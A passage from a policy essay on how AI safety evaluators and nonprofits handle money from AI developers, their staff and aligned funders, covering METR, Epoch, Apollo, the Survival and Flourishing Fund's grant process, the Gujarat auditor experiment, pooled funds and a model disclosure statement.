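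The main argument against refusing is that it can leave important work undone. METR competes for researchers with the developers it evaluates, and Barnes wrote that fundraising limited its hiring to some degree, especially as developers' pay rose. If METR turns down $3 million and no other donor replaces it, the research that money would have funded doesn't get done. That research could have been more useful than the credibility gained by refusing, particularly if only a few people can do it.

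Refusing donations also leaves other forms of dependence in place. METR still relies on developers for free access to their models, which Barnes listed among its conflicting incentives. A group that turns away companies may also come to rely more on one philanthropic funder. Of the roughly $50 million in donations since 2022 for which Epoch's page gives amounts, about 96% came from Coefficient Giving. The largest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is about a third of the three-year renewal. These figures leave out Epoch's contracts and smaller gifts, so Coefficient's share of its total income is lower, but that share would rise if Epoch gave up its company contracts.

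Refusing company money also doesn't stop companies from questioning a group's funders. Tarbell pays for fellows to work in newsrooms, and Time alone has had four, according to Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*. OpenAI complained privately to NBC News that Tarbell had paid the reporter who wrote a story on NBC's site, and that the story mentioned one of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, among other groups. *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics* (Roush, 2025) quotes Semafor's account of the complaint. OpenAI had an obvious interest in discrediting the story, but it had a fair point, because the institute campaigns on AI risk and has its own view of OpenAI. Tarbell's policy protects its reporters from the influence of company money, but not from the influence of its other funders.

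### Donors who never give an instruction

Holly Elmore's complaint about Coefficient's refusal to fund PauseAI US assumes that its grantmakers favour Anthropic, consciously or not. A critic within effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good, has made a broader argument that doesn't depend on any single grantmaker's motives.

Anthropic's employees share colleagues, friends, sources of advice and a financial interest in the company. Each gives to groups whose work seems sensible to them. Most will see the sense in funding an evaluator whose tests help Anthropic follow its own safety policy, but not a group that wants Anthropic to stop training models. Suppose 1,000 employees each give $50,000 a year, and only 5% would consider the second group. That group can compete for only $2.5 million of the $50 million, even though nobody told donors to exclude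 it. Groups that notice this may change their work to appeal to the other 95%.

The critic made three predictions for the following five years. Money from Anthropic shares would grow to more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits. Funding for groups that had called for binding limits on frontier AI would grow more slowly than average. And METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it found substantial money from governments or others outside the industry. The critic would accept being wrong if more than half the money came from outside the industry and if funded groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

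It's good that these predictions can fail, but some would show more than others. Anthropic's staff could pass 40% just by giving a lot, even if they gave to their harshest critics. The result would also depend on how to count Good Ventures, whose public filings don't separate Facebook money from Anthropic money. The prediction about METR is even weaker, because METR refuses gifts that other evaluators can take. Slower growth could result from that policy, so it would be weak evidence of donors' bias.

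The prediction about groups that want binding limits is the most useful, but such a group can also grow slowly because donors think its campaign won't work. Transformer expects that groups that want less regulation, such as the Abundance Institute, won't get much from Anthropic's donors either. That would fit donors acting on their beliefs about AI as well as donors protecting their shares. A fairer comparison would take groups of similar size and record and see whether Anthropic's employees fund the ones that want binding limits or the ones that don't.

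Anthropic's employees may also not act as one group, because there are more than 5,000 of them and they disagree about the company's plans. METR's supporters already include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the UK's AI Security Institute, none of which depends on Anthropic's staff. If such funders grow quickly enough, a shared blind spot among the employees will do less damage.

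An organisation can't escape this effect entirely by refusing the money. Many people at AI safety nonprofits already share a worldview with Anthropic's employees and would probably choose similar research whoever paid for it. But refusing does prevent the organisation's budget from depending on its staff keeping that worldview.

### The case for accepting with conditions

AI developers can best afford to pay for testing their models. If charities pay for every check on a company worth more than $1 trillion, their donors are subsidising its shareholders. Those donors could instead pay for research that no company would commission. Apollo argues that evaluation should develop like larger, established industries, where evaluators charge fairly for their work.

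Apollo's conditions aim to make a developer's payment as ordinary as possible. It charges a fair market price and rejects any deal in which payment depends on the outcome. It also refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Unlike a fee for a defined piece of work, a grant on top of that fee could be a reward for being agreeable. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not work on its evaluation. Epoch similarly aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't accidentally subsidise its partners.

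These rules don't solve the problem of repeat business. A developer may pay in full for a damaging report and then hire someone else next year, so an evaluator that needs the next contract has a reason to be gentle even though its fee doesn't depend on the result. Conditions about pay therefore work best for an evaluator with many clients, but there are only a handful of frontier developers.

Epoch's experience with FrontierMath shows why an organization has to set conditions before it starts the work. OpenAI funded the benchmark's development and was for a time the only AI company with access to it. According to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?*, this weakened confidence in the scores of OpenAI's own models. For future benchmarks, Epoch has promised to keep ownership and give AI companies equitable access, either by publishing the benchmark or by offering any company paid access. It could probably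 have asked OpenAI for the same terms at the start.

The youth institute, which started with a budget of $20 million a year, shows how much work company money can support. Common Sense told CNN that funders would have no say in the institute's operation or research. The institute alone decides what to publish. Common Sense Media (2026) bars funders' current employees and affiliates from its advisory board, though former employees can join. The announcement doesn't give the size of each contribution, so outsiders can't tell whether the institute could operate without money from Anthropic or the OpenAI Foundation.

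The Youth AI Safety Institute has so far been willing to criticise a funder's products. Its assessment of ChatGPT for Teens concludes that the teen mode "doesn't live up to OpenAI's promises". Common Sense's ratings also show no simple pattern of favouring funders. It rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk", the same as a Google Gemini product for schools, although Google isn't among the institute's listed funders. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reported that Claude got the milder rating of "moderate risk". Common Sense assessed these chatbots before it launched the institute, so the ChatGPT for Teens report is better evidence of how it behaves when it has company money. Renewal of the grants will be a harder test of its independence.

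### Are staff donations different?

Employees who donate are giving away their own money, which is the best reason to treat them differently from their employer. A junior engineer at Anthropic can't cut off an evaluator's access to Claude or choose who gets the next contract. If 200 engineers each give $2,000, no single donor can threaten the recipient by stopping. Some employees may also give because they are worried about their employer, and a ban on employee donations would stop them from paying for the scrutiny they want.

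Nolan reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic over safety in September 2026, spoke at the protest outside its headquarters two months later. As worded, METR's rule would have barred a gift from him in August but allowed one in October. It would also allow a gift from a former employee who had kept millions of dollars in Anthropic shares. An evaluator that cares about financial interests should therefore ask donors what they own as well as where they work.

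Staff gifts are harder to separate from company money when the employer matches them. With Anthropic's three-to-one match, a $100,000 gift can become $400,000, and a charity that accepts gifts from employees but not from companies has to decide what to do with the extra $300,000. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, took money mainly from individuals and foundations, but its *Gift Acceptance Policy* allowed some corporate contributions, including matching gifts, if the newsroom disclosed them fully. That exception is reasonable when a company doubles a $50 donation, but with Anthropic's match it could let in three times as much company money as the employee gave.

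There is even less reason to treat founders' money separately from the company's, because founders help control the company and any one of Anthropic's seven could give more than an evaluator's entire budget. An evaluator that refuses $1 million from Anthropic would have little reason to accept it from the person who runs the company.

An evaluator could sort donors by role instead of employer, as METR did in March. Its category of people it worked with on major risk decisions was good because it could include a fairly junior employee who handles METR's reports. But roles change with every project, and someone has to track them. For an evaluator that judges a few large developers, a ban on donations from all their employees is simpler and probably better. A group that studies the mathematics of learning and never judges companies would benefit much less from such a ban.

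### What FTX's grantees learned

When FTX went bankrupt, its philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, could no longer pay grants it had promised, and some nonprofits had already planned around them. Others had received their money and then faced clawbacks, which are demands from a bankrupt donor's estate to return gifts so it can repay creditors. In the US, an estate can generally pursue gifts made in the two years before the bankruptcy, and the charity may have already spent the money.

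Donations from Anthropic's employees carry less of this second risk. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that these donations wouldn't face clawbacks even if the whole AI industry collapsed, because the money comes from legitimately earned shares. He is probably right in nearly all cases. A fall in the share price doesn't make an earlier gift recoverable, though an individual donor could still go bankrupt.

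Relying on promised money carries much the same risk. Suppose an employee promises a charity 10,000 Anthropic shares. They were worth about $972,000 at the close of the first day of trading and $828,000 three trading days later. A charity that had hired people based on the first figure would be $144,000 short, even if the employee kept the promise. A charity should therefore count pledged shares as worth nothing in its budget until it has received and sold them.

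A charity should also count funders whose wealth came from the same source as one funder, since Moskovitz's money can reach it through several of them. Before FTX collapsed, a charity with grants from both the Future Fund and an FTX executive would have depended on FTX wealth for both.

FTX still affects which money some charities will take. In September 2026 Tarbell returned all $28,650 it had raised through the Manifund platform and stopped using the platform because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who used to run FTX's sister trading firm and pleaded guilty to fraud. The refund was less than half a percent of the additional $6.4 million Tarbell had been trying to raise for its 2026 plans. A charity that gets a quarter of its budget from one source would lose a much larger share of its funding by refusing that source's money.

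### A decision procedure

Suppose an evaluator spends $6 million a year, has $2 million in reserves, and gets $1.5 million of its budget from four sources, all people or organizations linked to one developer. Its director needs to know what kind of money this is, how closely it is connected to decisions about the developer, how much of the budget it covers, and whether the evaluator could keep operating without it.

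| Source | Amount | Closeness to decisions about the developer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees for testing the developer's models | $600,000 | The developer uses the results when it decides on releases | Limit |
| Gift from the developer's head of safety | $200,000 | She decides how the developer responds to the reports | Refuse |
| Gifts from 20 of its engineers | $300,000 | None of them deals with the evaluator | Accept |
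| Grant from a fund whose main donor invested in the developer | $400,000 | The donor has no role in running the company | Accept |

The director should first trace each payment to its source. If the developer had matched the engineers' gifts three to one, $225,000 of the $300,000 would be company money and should be counted with the fees. The director should also check whether the evaluator received any of the money as shares and still holds them, and if so, sell them.

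The head of safety is too close to the evaluator's work for it to accept her gift. The evaluator's reports could make her work look good or bad, and she could stop giving after a bad one. If another donor replaces her $200,000, the budget stays at $6 million, of which $1.3 million, or 22%, is company-linked.

No particular percentage is safe. METR's earlier limit of less than half would have let this evaluator take nearly $3 million from a developer's employees, and losing that would probably have ruined it. But a limit is useful if the board sets it before an offer arrives, since it's tempting to raise it when a donor offers more. The limit should apply to the total from everyone linked to the same developer, so that ten gifts from colleagues aren't counted as ten independent sources.

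The evaluator's reserves are a better guide to how much it can afford to take. If it always keeps three months' spending, or $1.5 million, to pay staff through their notice periods and finish its current tests, it has only $500,000 of its $2 million to cover lost income. Spending the full $2 million would replace the $1.3 million for about 18 months, but would leave nothing for those staff and tests.

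The director should then ask how much money the evaluator could lose in the year after a damaging report. The developer might cancel its $600,000 of testing, and the engineers might stop giving their $300,000. The fund would probably keep giving, since its donor has other investments and doesn't run the company. The evaluator would then lose $900,000, which is $400,000 more than it can spare. It should therefore take no more than $200,000 a year in fees from this developer until its reserves reach $2.4 million. It could also take the full $600,000 under a contract that the developer can't cancel and that lasts long enough for the evaluator to find other clients.

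The answer depends heavily on the size of the minimum reserve. A director who is comfortable with a reserve of two months' spending would have $1 million to spare and could keep all the fees. But if $500,000 of the reserves came from restricted gifts for other projects, the evaluator would have nothing to spare. Because restricted gifts can be spent only on their own projects, the evaluator can build up its reserves only with general support.

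A crash in AI shares could be worse than an angry developer, because the fund and the engineers might stop giving just as the developer cuts its testing budget. The evaluator would then lose the whole $1.3 million, and perhaps some of its other donors too. It doesn't have to be able to cover that whole loss to be independent, since nobody would be punishing it for its findings, but the director should decide in advance which work would stop. If the fund's main donor went bankrupt, as FTX did, the evaluator might have to return last year's $400,000 as well as replace next year's. That $800,000 would also be more than it could spare.

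Other organizations can reach different decisions about the same offers. A laboratory that studies the theory of learning could take the head of safety's $200,000, because its papers don't affect how anyone judges her work. An evaluator that hopes to review the developer's safety claims under a rule like Anthropic's should turn down the engineers' $300,000 as well as hers. If 20 of the developer's shareholders supply 5% of the evaluator's budget each year, the evaluator will struggle to show that it has no financial interest in the developer's success.

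## Separating the payer from the choice of grants and the findings

An evaluator that accepts $600,000 from a developer still has to stop the developer from using the money to influence its work. The developer could pick an evaluator it expects to be lenient, delay an awkward report or cancel next year's contract. Each of the usual safeguards blocks one or two of these and does little about the rest.

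| Safeguard | Influence it blocks | Influence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Outside administration | The company chooses who gets its money | The company writes the fund's purpose and decides whether to pay again |
| Recusal | Someone with a personal stake votes on a grant | The remaining members may share the same interest |
| Irrevocable multi-year payment | The company stops paying after a bad report | The company picks a friendly evaluator at the start, or waits for the renewal |
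| Right to publish | The company suppresses a finding | The company refuses the access that would have led to one |
| Pooled payment | One company rewards or punishes its own evaluator | All the companies may prefer easy tests |
| Assignment by an outsider | The company shops for a lenient evaluator | The company limits access to its models |

### Payment terms and the right to publish

If the developer pays a nonrefundable $1.8 million in advance for three years of testing, a damaging report in the first year won't reduce the evaluator's income for two years. But by the middle of the third year, the evaluator wants a new contract and again has a reason to soften its findings. The developer could instead add another year to the contract every year, so that the evaluator always has at least two years of paid work ahead. The developer would then decide on renewal more often, but an evaluator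 that wasn't renewed would have time to find other clients.

The right to publish needs a deadline, because a company can bury a report by commenting on it slowly. A workable clause might read:

> The Evaluator may publish any finding 30 days after sending the Developer a draft. The Developer may ask the Evaluator to remove details that would help an attacker. If they disagree, [a named expert] shall decide within seven days. The Evaluator shall publish the number of passages it removed.

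Thirty days is too long if the developer plans to release the model in two weeks, so a contract for pre-release tests should tie the deadline to the release date.

Pooling contributions makes it harder for one company to retaliate. If five developers each pay $2 million a year into a $10 million fund, a developer angry about one report can withdraw only a fifth of the money. But all five might prefer tests that are easy to pass, and a pooled fund can serve its contributors' shared interest, as the Council for Tobacco Research did. A pool therefore needs an administrator that its contributors can't replace or overrule.

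### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, now manages the AI Safety Fund directly. The four companies and several philanthropic donors, including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, have backed the fund with more than $10 million since October 2023, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, administered the fund at first, but in June 2025 it announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over.

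The change matters because the fund supports independent research on frontier models and aims to enable outsiders to run standardised evaluations. A researcher whose work embarrassed OpenAI could previously say that Meridian, which had no AI models of its own, had administered the grant, but would now have to say that it came from OpenAI's trade association.

There is no sign that the Forum sought this role to control the research, or that it has turned down a project to protect a member. When Meridian closed, somebody had to take over managing the money, and the Forum was the obvious candidate. The Forum's staff may also know better than Meridian's did which technical problems are delaying safety work.

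But the Forum has also narrowed what the fund pays for, and the remaining money will go to "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks. Whoever lists those bottlenecks therefore decides most of what researchers will study. Even an excellent list written by the companies' association could omit the question of whether its members keep their safety promises.

A restriction on how money is used can survive a change of administrator because it applies to the money whoever holds it, but the donors' choice of who selects the grants lasts only if they also put it in writing. The philanthropic donors could have required the fund to pass to another outside administrator if Meridian closed, as clause 6 of the sample agreement names someone to take over a donor's powers. They could still ask the Forum to appoint an outside administrator, though most of the money may already be committed.

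### The Alignment Project

Company donors are further from the decisions in the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. The institute says the project's backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, as well as government bodies from Canada and Australia. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage selection in which the institute screens short expressions of interest against set criteria and then assesses full applications.

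OpenAI put $7.5 million into this process in February 2026. Business Today reported that Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, administers the grant, and that the institute oversees the programme through its existing grantmaking. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the purpose broadly, as research on reducing the risks from misaligned AI, without favouring a particular method.

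The timing supports OpenAI's claim that it doesn't influence the choice of projects. The UK AI Security Institute launched the fund in July 2025, seven months before the gift, and later announced its first 60 grants together with £12 million of new funding. At the exchange rate Business Today used, OpenAI's gift was worth about £6 million, or half of the new money. If reviewers had already ranked the proposals when OpenAI offered the money, the gift only let the institute fund more proposals from the list. The institute could show this by publishing the date it fixed the ranking.

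The fund has one personal link to OpenAI through Zico Kolter, a director of the OpenAI Foundation. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that he sits on the fund's advisory board. He joined the board well before OpenAI gave its grant, so his seat is unlikely to have been a condition of the money. Still, he should not advise on proposals to test OpenAI's models. The board would lose little by his recusal because it has other experts. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio, Shafi Goldwasser and Lincoln as members too.

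The fund's computing support also links grantees to the companies. Transformer reported that Amazon Web Services and Anthropic would supply grantees with dedicated computing. A researcher who takes only cash from the fund has no dealings with either company, but one who builds a two-year project on Anthropic's computing might worry about losing access to it, even though the institute made the award.

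OpenAI can also decline to give again. This is a minor problem for the institute, which has many other backers. It would be more serious if the fund mainly looked for faults in OpenAI's products, but much of the research is theoretical and unlikely to threaten the company. The Alignment Project is a good model of how to take a company's money for basic research, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI would be as comfortable with a fund that tested ChatGPT.

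### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides money

Jaan Tallinn, who invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, hands much of the work of choosing grants to "recommenders", who assess the applications, but he decides how much weight each recommender gets. People in the field sometimes say that he leaves his grant decisions to others because of his conflict of interest, which is only partly true.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had 12 recommenders in 2025, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Six worked on the main track, three on the fairness track, and three on the freedom track. Each recommender estimated how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, given what the applicant would already have. The recommenders then discussed and revised their estimates. Tallinn then recorded how much he valued passing each extra dollar through each recommender.

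Software combines the two sets of estimates and allocates the budget in increments, typically of $1,000. Each increment goes to the recommender whose next dollar the funder values most, and then to the applicant whom that recommender values most. The values then fall, and the software repeats the process until the money runs out.

The table shows a small invented case with a budget of $400,000, two recommenders called Ana and Ben, and steps of $100,000.

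| Value of the next $100,000 | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's value for Ana | 10 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Funder's value for Ben | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Ana's value for an evaluator | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Ana's value for a theory group | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana's value for a campaign group | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's value for an evaluator | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben's value for a theory group | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
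| Ben's value for a campaign group | 8 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The first $100,000 goes through Ana, because the funder values her at 10 and Ben at 7, and she gives it to the evaluator. The second also goes through Ana (8 against 7), and she picks the evaluator again. The third goes through Ben (7 against 6), who picks the campaign group. The fourth goes through Ana (6 against 5), who gives it to the theory group because she values that at 4 and a third payment to the evaluator at 2. The evaluator ends up with $200,000, and the other two groups get $100,000 each.

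The campaign group got its money because Ben liked it, even though Ana thought it was nearly worthless. The process deliberately favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited about. An unpopular critic is therefore less likely to be excluded because of a blind spot among the recommenders, as long as one of them doesn't have it.

But suppose the funder had valued Ben's first $100,000 at 4 instead of 7. Ana would then direct all four payments, the theory group would get $200,000, and the campaign group would get nothing, without the funder ever having to score it. The funder might have good reasons for trusting Ana more, but an outsider who saw only the final grants couldn't tell those reasons from a wish to avoid funding the campaign.

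Tallinn could also make final adjustments to the grant amounts in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund says in an undated description that funders agree on the recommenders and "always have final say". According to Zvi's *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, recommenders judged charities that year by Tallinn's own charitable goals. But the fund lets assessors support work outside its funders' priorities.

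A recommender from the 2026 round complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* about slow decisions and faulty software, but credited the method with avoiding large-scale delegation of power and keeping the giving responsive to the funders' views. This is an advantage when the donor has no conflict of interest, but it also means that a donor who owns shares in an overseen company receives organised expert advice and still decides which grants to make.

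Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that operates the process, can also refuse to handle a grant it considers too risky. In 2026 it asked a panel of outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). The panel has no formal power. Four of its nine members have agreed to be named, and at least three of them, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received money in the same year's main round. These organisations may know the applicants' work better than anyone, but they also compete with some applicants for funding.

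The grants are better evidence of Tallinn's good faith than the method is. In 2025 the fund recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the race to build superintelligent AI. Of this, $1,561,000 came from the freedom track. Two of the six main-track recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead the institute. In an earlier round, recommenders with a conflict of interest couldn't fund the group concerned, but their colleagues could. If the same rule applied in 2025, it kept Bourgon and Soares from funding their own institute while still allowing others to fund it.

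PauseAI Global received $1,017,000 of Tallinn's money in the 2026 round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An investor who mainly wanted to protect his Anthropic shares would be unlikely to fund a campaign to pause AI development. But the next funder to use the process would have the same powers and may be less fair-minded.

The 2026 eligibility rules could also affect critics of AI companies. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes policies meant to keep the fund from giving a large fraction of its money to "advocacy" projects. The fund may have had legal or political reasons for these policies, but groups that campaign for limits on AI developers are among the most likely to lose funding. Another recommender commented that the fund had suggested they wait until September, when it would have a final policy, before writing about the issue that concerned them most.

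A funder with shares in AI companies could keep the method and fix much of this by committing to the recommenders' weights before seeing any scores, and by making no final adjustment for applicants that evaluate or campaign against those companies. In the example, the funder would commit to a weight of 7 for Ben before learning that he liked the campaign group.

The fund already uses another safeguard, matching pledges, which bring in a second payer. In 2025 the fund recommended $548,000 for METR, but $428,000 of that depended on METR raising the same amount from others. The drawback is that METR couldn't count on the $428,000 until other donors had given.

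### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these arrangements change findings comes from audits of factories in Gujarat, India. The state requires many polluting plants to submit regular audits by outside firms. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under different rules.

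These plants no longer chose their auditors but were assigned them at random. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and were more honest under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better people.

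The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. If emissions followed a bell curve, the average plant under the new rules would have polluted less than about 58% of plants under the old ones. This modest reduction came from changing the auditors' incentives, without tightening the pollution limits.

The experiment in Gujarat tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. The auditors also knew that someone might check their readings. An AI fund that copied only the central payment, and let developers keep choosing their evaluators, therefore couldn't expect the same 80% improvement.

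### What carries over to AI

Back-checks would be the easiest part to copy. Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tests on a model, and a fund pays a second evaluator to repeat 10 of them, chosen at random. If the first evaluator had softened five results, the second would have a 69% chance of repeating at least one of those five tests. If the first had softened only one result, the chance would be 20%. Back-checks are therefore better at deterring repeated softening than at catching a single instance.

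A back-check requires the developer to keep the exact version of the model available and the first evaluator to record its settings. The two evaluators also need to agree beforehand how much their scores could differ by chance. Back-checks work less well for judgements. An engineer can measure the soot from a chimney again, but no measurement can determine whether a developer's argument that its model is safe is good enough, so a second opinion can reveal a disagreement without settling who is right.

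Random assignment is harder with so few evaluators. If three organisations can test a model for bioweapons risk, and a fund draws one at random each year, the developer has a one-in-three chance of getting the same evaluator two years running. Evaluators also specialise, and one that is good at testing for hacking skills may be useless at biology. A fund could draw at random within each speciality, or choose the evaluator itself. Either would stop the developer from shopping for a lenient evaluator, which matters more than the randomness.

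The biggest difference is legal. Gujarat's auditors had a right to enter the plant and a numerical limit to measure against, and the regulator could punish violations. Plants probably cut their emissions because an honest report could lead to punishment. A developer that takes part voluntarily can respond to an honest report by not inviting evaluators the next year. Random assignment and central payment might still make voluntary evaluations more truthful, but the evidence from Gujarat gives little reason to expect them to make developers behave better without some penalty.

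### Who would pay under recent proposals and laws

The proposal closest to the Gujarat system is *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). AI companies would pay into a fund run by an independent nonprofit, with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million by Koivula and Tlaie's estimate.

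That range is already out of date. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects that year. A 0.05% charge would raise about $360 million from the four companies, around 36 times the AI Safety Fund's original $10 million. The true sum would be lower, because some of that spending is unrelated to general-purpose AI. The formula would also charge OpenAI and Anthropic too little, since they rent much of their computing from companies that own the data centres. A charge based on spending on computing, whether owned or rented, would be fairer.

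Koivula and Tlaie propose rotating assessors after a set period, as Britain does with auditors of listed companies, and giving them a protected way to report interference. The British rules let an audit firm stay for up to 20 years, so an AI fund would need a much shorter limit. But each new assessor would have to learn how the developer's systems work before it could find subtle problems.

The plan's weak point is how it would start. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum could begin by expanding the AI Safety Fund. The plan cites Meridian's role as a precedent for outside administration, but Meridian had announced its closure the month before. Contributions would also be voluntary at first, so a company could leave after a bad year. Only a compulsory levy would prevent that. One of the two proposers was a fellow at SaferAI, which could receive money from such a fund. That is a reason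 for someone else to write the rules on who qualifies as an assessor, though not a reason to reject the idea.

An audit law such as Illinois's instead creates demand for audits, which could give evaluators more clients. But unless the law names another payer, the developer hires and pays the auditor, as plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. The main protection is then the auditor's reputation. Arthur Andersen had a good reputation until it failed to expose the fraud at Enron, an energy company that also paid it millions in consulting fees.

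California's proposed auditor registry, Assembly Bill 1405 of 2025, deals with that problem more directly. AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. A registry can keep a dishonest auditor from moving quietly to the next client. It does less about an honest auditor who resolves every doubt in the developer's favour, and it doesn't by itself change who pays the auditor.

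The American system for overseeing auditors is a compromise between these laws and a pooled fund. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect auditors' work. Companies kept paying their own auditors, and a fee on listed companies provided most of the board's funding. An AI version could be much cheaper than a fund that paid for every evaluation. If back-checks covered a fifth of tests and cost as much per test as the originals, the levy would need to raise about 20% of what developers spent on testing.

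In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for a time. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Who pays depends on the evaluator. METR refuses money from AI companies, so its donors pay its staff during their eight weeks at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays |
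|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund proposed by Koivula and Tlaie | The fund | AI companies, perhaps with philanthropists |
| Audit law, as in Illinois | The developer, unless the law provides otherwise | The developer, unless the law provides otherwise |
| Auditor registry, as proposed in California | The developer, from enrolled auditors | The developer, unless another law provides otherwise |
| METR's work inside Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR's donors |
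| Inspections between developers | Not settled | Not settled, though donors would fund a prize for starting them |

The last row refers to a prize for getting frontier developers to inspect each other's security, under independent supervision, before they release models. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's operating company is offering $5 million to $20 million. Tallinn has promised the first $5 million and will add up to $5 million more if other funders give twice as much. Rivals have the skills to find each other's weaknesses and no wish to play them down. They may also want to slow each other down or learn trade secrets, so the supervisor would need to be independent of all of them.

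METR's arrangement separates payment from findings more completely than any other in the table. But Anthropic still helped choose the evaluator, and it can decline to invite METR back when the eight weeks end. Changing who pays won't solve that, so evaluators would need either a legal right of access, like the one Gujarat's auditors had, or promises from several developers to give access for years at a time and let someone else decide who uses it.

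## Disclosing funding, restrictions and personal ties

Few AI evaluators work under rules like those in the Gujarat experiment, so readers usually have to judge for themselves how far to trust a funded report. They need to know who paid, how much, and what the recipient could spend the money on. They also need to know who had rights over the data and the text, and whether the people who made the decisions had ties to anyone affected. If a report only thanks a company for its support, readers learn only who paid.

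### A model statement

The statement below is for the evaluator in the earlier example, which spends $6 million a year and gets $600,000 of it in fees from one developer.

> (1) Developer X paid us $600,000 for this report and two others, about 10% of our income this year. It also gave us free model access worth about $150,000 at list price. (2) Under the contract, we could spend the money only on testing released models for hacking and biological risks. (3) We own all 200 test questions. Developer X has seen 40 of them and none of the answers. It received a draft 30 days before publication and asked for nine changes. We made four, which corrected errors or removed details that would help an attacker. (4) Five people designed, scored or approved this report. One owns more than $50,000 of shares in Developer Y and did not score Y's models. Another is married to an employee of Developer X,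 and a colleague with no such tie repeated her scoring. (5) The contract lets us publish all of this and share it with anyone who works on the tests. We last updated this statement on 1 October 2026.

Clause 2 shows readers what the report couldn't have found, such as a problem in a model that the developer uses only internally. For a gift, it should also specify whether the restriction is legally binding or only a preference. Clause 4 gives a minimum size for the shareholding and names nobody, which protects staff privacy but still lets readers see what the evaluator did about each tie.

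The evaluator should agree on the wording of its disclosure with the developer before signing the contract, because afterwards the developer has little reason to allow an embarrassing sentence. When a donor has good reason to stay anonymous, the evaluator could say that an accountant has confirmed that the donor neither works for an AI developer nor owns shares in one.

### FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems in Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, according to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The public learned of OpenAI's support only when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on the benchmark. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch had said models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored less than 2%.

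| Date | What happened | What outsiders could then know |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch announced the benchmark, having asked OpenAI for permission to name it | Nothing about OpenAI |
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announced o3, and Epoch thanked OpenAI in its paper | That OpenAI had supported the work |
| January 2025 | A contractor complained on the forum LessWrong, and Epoch explained the contract | Who owned the problems and who could see them |
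| June 2025 | Epoch promised to tell all future contributors who was paying | That it had told only those who asked |
| June 2026 | Epoch released a corrected version of the benchmark | OpenAI's funding and access, from a notice on the benchmark's page |

More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. According to the LessWrong post described in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, they didn't know OpenAI was involved, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. The confidentiality agreements they had signed covered only the problems.

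Epoch and OpenAI share responsibility for the incomplete disclosure of OpenAI's funding. Their contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI publicly without its permission, but allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch told only some of them, and its accounts differ on whether those people learned which company it was. A mathematician who didn't want to help AI developers could have declined the work without knowing the company's name. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

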